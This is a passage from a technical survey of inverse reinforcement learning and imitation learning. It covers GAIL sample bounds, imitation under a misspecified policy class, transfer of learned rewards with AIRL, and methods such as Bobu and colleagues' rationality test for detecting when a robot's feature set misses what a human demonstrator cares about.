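Restricting the discriminator solves this problem. Arora and colleagues proved that for discriminators with $p$ parameters, the measured distance is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one once the number of samples reaches roughly $p\log(p/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. With that many samples, the sample averages are accurate for all the distinct discriminators at once, because there are few enough of them. But this weaker distance can be close to zero for two very different distributions, just as a short feature list can fail to distinguish them. *On Computation and Generalization of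 Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* extends the argument to imitation learning, for both kernel and neural rewards.

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a guarantee that accounts for two effects of the discriminator class. A simpler class lowers the estimation error, but a richer class can represent the true reward with fewer functions. Using fewer functions helps because their errors add. If the reward is the sum of three functions in the class and the learner matches each to within 0.1, its total error can reach 0.3.

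GAIL needs less data than its parameter count suggests. On Ant, it came within 3% of the expert's score with 25 demonstrations, or about 1,250 state-action pairs, even though its discriminator had more than 20,000 parameters. The sample bound gives no guarantee in this case because it is based on the number of parameters and doesn't account for the small training steps and regularisation that also restrict a discriminator.

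### When the learner cannot act like the expert

A learner can have the right cost class and still be unable to imitate the expert. A self-driving car may not recognise a police officer's hand signals, and a humanoid robot may be unable to jump as high as a person. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem, assuming that the true reward belongs to the reward class but the expert's policy is not one the learner can carry out. Adding cost features doesn't help in this case. Nor does a larger policy network help if the learner's cost has no feature for pedestrians.

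The cost class matters more when the learner can't match the expert exactly. The learner must then make some mistakes, and the worst-case cost determines which ones training penalizes most.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations is not the main obstacle. When the learner knows how the environment behaves, a tournament between all pairs of candidate policies finds one close to the best available, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. But a fixed error remains, proportional to the distance between the expert's occupancy measure and the nearest one the learner can produce.

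A million candidate policies would need about 500 billion comparisons. A result by Jia and colleagues rules out a general shortcut. With two actions and a horizon of 30 steps, some problems have about a billion candidate policies, and any successful method needs a number of queries proportional to that number, even if it can query how good each of the expert's options is.

Practical methods therefore need an extra assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that, in the states the expert visits, some available policy can improve on the current one nearly as much as an unrestricted policy could. Their algorithm, GUITAR, trains the policy from states in the demonstrations instead of always starting at the beginning. The error from the limited policy class grows only in proportion to the horizon.

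Practising from the expert's states is wasteful if the learner can't reach them. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore also start practice from states in other recordings, such as a similar robot's clumsy attempts. In a maze where a barrier blocked a four-legged robot from the expert's path, they found that starting from states the robot could reach worked better than starting from the expert's states.

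### From one environment to another

Not every reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour transfers to a new setting. The true reward does, which fits the common view, repeated by Abbeel and Ng, that the reward function is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose a robot has a left and a right button, and its charger is on the right. One cost penalises every step spent away from the charger, and another penalises pressing the left button. With either cost, the robot goes right. If somebody swaps the wires, a robot trained with the first cost learns to press left and reaches the charger, while one trained with the second still presses right and moves away from it.

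This is a case of a general ambiguity, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function $h$ of the state and change the cost to

$$c'(s,a,s') = c(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel except for $-h(s_0)$, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. But a learner whose cost depends only on the state and action has to replace $h(s')$ with its average under the training environment. In a new environment that average is wrong, and the terms no longer cancel.

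*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2018) introduced AIRL, which is designed to separate the two parts. Its discriminator contains a reward $g(s)$ that depends only on the state, plus a term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. The paper proves that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and satisfies a condition on how its states connect.

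*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested whether a reward learned in one environment could train a new policy in another. One test moved the wall in a small maze so that the agent had to go round the other side. A harder test disabled two legs of a four-legged robot, which then needed a different gait. When the learned reward depended only on the state, the maze agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The robot learned to move, but scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, transfer failed in both tests.

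A smaller class of rewards therefore transferred better. However, a state-only reward can't penalize wasting fuel or braking hard unless the state records them.

With linear features, ambiguity means that some changes to the weights don't change the behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ in a direction where the loss has no curvature. In the earlier example of police on motorcycles, moving weight from "near police" to "near a motorcycle" doesn't change behaviour on the training road, but it does on other roads.

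Near-ties can also prevent the result from transferring. Suppose actions have deterministic outcomes, the entropy bonus has strength one, and the loss has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. After 100 demonstrations, the typical error in the weights is 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Both errors add the same small amount to the divergence in the training environment, so the $1/n$ rate there does not guarantee a small divergence in a new environment.

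Demonstrations from a second environment can resolve the ambiguity. Earlier work had shown that two experts with the same reward are enough if their policies are fully known and their environments differ in a way that a yes-or-no algebraic test can detect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that passing this test does not guarantee an accurate reward when the learner has only demonstrations. Two almost identical environments can pass, and a small error in estimating the policies can then cause a large error in the reward.

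They replaced the test with a measure of how much the environments differ. The measure is based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetected. If the environments differ enough, a reward learned from both experts transfers to any change in how actions lead to new states. With a single expert, they could guarantee transfer only to small changes, and only under further conditions.

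## Can a learner tell that a feature is missing?

A learner that matches feature expectations measures error with its own features, so it can reach zero measured error while the true cost stays high, as the five-cell corridor showed. Haug and colleagues add that two policies can both look optimal to the learner even when one has a positive true reward and the other a negative one. To notice the problem, the learner needs evidence beyond the feature totals it has matched.

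### Testing on held-out demonstrations

A designer can fit the weights to some of the demonstrations and test the result on the rest. The test has to compare the learner's routes or actions with the demonstrator's. Comparing feature totals would reveal only sampling error, because the totals also leave out the missing feature.

In the earlier example, a driver avoids route A, which passes a school, and takes the equally short route B. A model that uses only length splits short trips evenly between the two, so under that model the chance that ten short trips in a row all take B is about 1 in 1,000. Ten such trips are therefore strong evidence that something besides length matters. But this test works only if the log records which route the driver took, not just the length of each trip.

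The length-only model gives the driver's trips an average log probability of −0.95, against −0.33 for a model based on how often the driver takes each route. The gap shows that the features miss something predictable. The −0.95 alone wouldn't show this, since an erratic driver would also be hard to predict. Robots with continuous movements almost never repeat a path exactly, so the designer can't count paths and needs a second, more flexible model for comparison. In Barnes and colleagues' work on Google Maps, the separate weights for road segments served a similar purpose.

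A learner can't detect a missing feature by testing on held-out demonstrations from the same places if a measured feature is always a proxy for it, as motorcycles were for police in the earlier example.

### Treating apparent irrationality as a warning

People usually give a household robot only a few demonstrations, which leaves little to hold out for testing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs just one input from a person. If the person cares about a feature the robot lacks, no weighting of the known features will make their behaviour look rational. The test was designed for pushes on a moving robot arm. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended it to full demonstrations, where the calculation is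 easier to follow.

They add one number, $\beta$, to the maximum-entropy model:

$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{-\beta\, w\cdot\Phi(\tau')}},$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ again gives the feature totals along a path. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always choose the cheapest path. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the weights, and they keep the weight vector at length one, since otherwise a larger $w$ would have the same effect as a larger $\beta$. The procedure has four steps:

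1. Generate 1,500 alternative paths by planning with random weights.
2. List candidate explanations. With three features they used 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, and gave every pair the same initial probability.
3. After each demonstration, multiply each pair's probability by the formula above and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
4. Find the most probable $\beta$ for each weight vector. If all of these are below a threshold, flag the features as insufficient.

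Suppose a robot can carry a cup along four paths, whose totals for closeness to the laptop and height above the table are $(1,3)$, $(3,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,3)$. A person who wants the cup kept away from their body demonstrates the $(3,3)$ path. The probability of this choice is 0.25 at $\beta = 0$ and about 0.08 at $\beta = 1$, whether the weights are equal or all on one feature. A low $\beta$ therefore fits best under every weighting, and the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the demonstration.

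In a test of this, 12 people guided a real robot arm with seven joints as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

| Request | Robot has the feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | Correct weights and high $\beta$ for 10 of the 12 people | Correct weights, lower $\beta$ |
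| Avoid your own body | No | Low $\beta$ for every weighting | Low $\beta$, with more certainty |
| Avoid your own body, from another starting position | No | For some people, high $\beta$ on avoiding the laptop; for others, low $\beta$ | Fairly low $\beta$, with the laptop slightly favoured |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | Several weightings plausible | Correct weights, fairly high $\beta$ |

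In the third row, some people's paths away from their body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop, so the test did not detect the missing feature. The same would happen in the four-path example if the path that avoided the person had totals of $(1,3)$.

### Learning less from a push

Checking every combination of weights and $\beta$ takes too long while an arm is moving. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues instead estimate

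$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push, and $\lambda$ sets how much people mind effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push almost straight down, so $u$ is close to $u^*$ and $\hat\beta$ is high. A sideways push may also lower the cup a little, but a much smaller push could have done that. With $k=7$, $\lambda=1$ and $\|u\|^2=10$, the estimate is 3.5 if $\|u^*\|^2$ is 9, but only 0.5 if it is 3.

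The robot converts $\hat\beta$ and the change in the features into a probability $p$ that the known features explain the push. It then updates its weights by the same rule as FERL, the feature-trace method, but multiplies the change by $p$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\, p\,\big[\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big],$$

where $\tau$ and $\tau_H$ are again the paths before and after the push, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a push would normally raise a weight by 0.4, it raises it by only 0.04 when $p$ is 0.1.

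The conversion needs examples of pushes that the features explain and pushes that they don't. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push the robot to correct the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from the person, then computed $\hat\beta$ with different features removed from the robot's list. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the list included the feature being corrected.

In Bobu and colleagues' second study, 12 participants corrected the cup's height or tilt while the robot learned. When the relevant feature was missing, the new rule left the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one than the ordinary rule did ($p = 0.001$). When the robot had the feature, the two rules didn't differ significantly. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new rule. They didn't rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they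 wanted. This makes sense because ignoring a push doesn't teach the robot what the person meant. The experimenters had also calibrated the method on height and tilt, so it is less clear how well it would work for a feature nobody had anticipated.

### A noisy person or a missing feature

A low $\beta$ can mean that a feature is missing or that the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an incomplete feature list from a wrong model of how people act. In their own data, most people asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, although moving it straight to the tabletop and keeping it there would have scored better on the feature for closeness to the table. Bobu and colleagues treat this as noise, but it could also be a preference for smooth movement that the three features only partly cover.

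More demonstrations help distinguish a missing feature from random mistakes, because the mistakes vary from one demonstration to the next while a missing feature affects them all in the same way. But habitual mistakes also repeat across demonstrations, so they can look like a missing feature. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both a person's reward and their way of making mistakes from their behaviour. A designer could get around this by first measuring how rationally a person acts on a task with a known goal. If the same person then looked much less rational on a new task, a missing feature would be a more likely explanation.

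A learner can also mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when the cost class is large. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that if the reward is unrestricted, any policy that takes every action with positive probability exactly fits a common model of noisy choice under some reward. The confidence test then never flags such a policy as irrational. A short feature list is more likely to leave something out, but it also makes the omission easier to detect.

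### When wrong assumptions go unnoticed

Skalse and Abate mainly ask whether IRL infers a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one when its model of the person is wrong but still fits the behaviour. They prove that if the learner assumes that people act optimally, this match is not guaranteed when people depart from the assumption in any way. If the learner instead uses the Boltzmann model, which assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected future reward, the optimal policies are still correct as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

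Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder. For this, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong $\beta$, and the maximum-causal-entropy model only a wrong weight on entropy. None of the standard models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how actions change the state.

The 2022 paper left open whether small mistakes cause only small errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answered this by measuring the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. If the discount factor or the assumed effect of actions on the state is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

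Small errors in the observed policy can be even worse, because the resulting error is not guaranteed to stay below the maximum of 1. For example, suppose one person very slightly prefers going left and another very slightly prefers going right. Under the Boltzmann model both act almost at random, so a small error in measuring their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how often such errors happen. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment from 2024, cites experiments in which wrong models of people caused large reward errors, though the errors were smaller when the models were less wrong. Both of Skalse and Abate's papers are mainly about finding out what people want. For imitation, a wrong reward does less harm if it still produces good behaviour.

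The results don't cover a missing feature, because they assume the true reward is in the learner's class. Under that assumption, Skalse and Abate find that restricting rewards to weighted sums of features changes little. The 2024 paper suggests a restricted class might avoid some of the worst cases, but only if it still contains the true reward.

### Showing the teacher what the robot expects

A teacher who can see what the robot has learned may spot a problem that the robot can't. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* by having people teach a learner to sort objects into three bins. Whenever the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated the bin where it expected the object to go.

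In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner two rules. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Some learners started with no preference between the rules, some started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, and some had no feature for shape. Everyone taught once without feedback and then once with it, so practice may account for some of the differences between the two rounds.

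Without feedback, people greatly overestimated how well the learner with no shape feature had learned the shape rule. Feedback made their estimates significantly more accurate, but also led them to give significantly more examples, and the learner's final performance got worse. People had shown it more objects from the outer ring, which it could fit only with the wrong features, and this may have interfered with what it had learned about the inner ring.

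It was reasonable to persist, because a learner biased towards the nearest bin also guesses wrongly on the outer ring at first, and in that condition feedback improved the final result. The teacher can distinguish bias from a missing feature only by giving more examples and seeing whether the guesses improve.

Huang and colleagues also simulated ideal teachers who considered several possible learners, each missing a different feature. These teachers could work out which feature was missing, but the correct answer was always among the possibilities they considered, whereas a real teacher would have to think of it first.

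Another study used a real PR2 robot that looked at the bin it expected. Only nine of the 17 participants realised what its gaze meant. The study tested the biased learner, not one with a missing feature, so it doesn't show whether people can detect a missing feature from a robot's gaze.

### Changing the environment

Feedback helps only when the robot's expectation is wrong. A car that has confused police with motorcycles, for example, would need feedback on a new road where the police drive cars.

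A learner that makes a mistake on the new road may be missing a feature, or it may have both features and have put the weight on the wrong one. Refitting the weights to demonstrations from both roads can show which. If the learner has a feature for police, moving the weight from motorcycles to police will fit both roads. If it has only the motorcycle feature, and civilians ride motorcycles on the new road, the first road requires a large weight and the second a weight of zero, so no single weight fits both. Bobu and colleagues similarly expect varied input to expose a missing feature, because each input may fit some weighting but eventually no weighting fits them all. A wrong model of the person could also cause this failure.

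Testing features in new scenes can reveal their flaws. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested FLEX, the method that edits features from typed corrections, on a simulated arm through five rounds of corrections, with different objects in each round. The experimenters scored the features from every round on all five scenes, including those the robot hadn't reached yet. FLEX scored well throughout after one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

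The experimenters could calculate these scores because they knew the true reward. Without that knowledge, a person has to notice the bad behaviour. Someone also has to choose which scenes to test, and a designer who never suspects that motorcycles matter has no reason to look for a road where the police drive cars. Testing in many different places makes it more likely that the problem will show up by chance.
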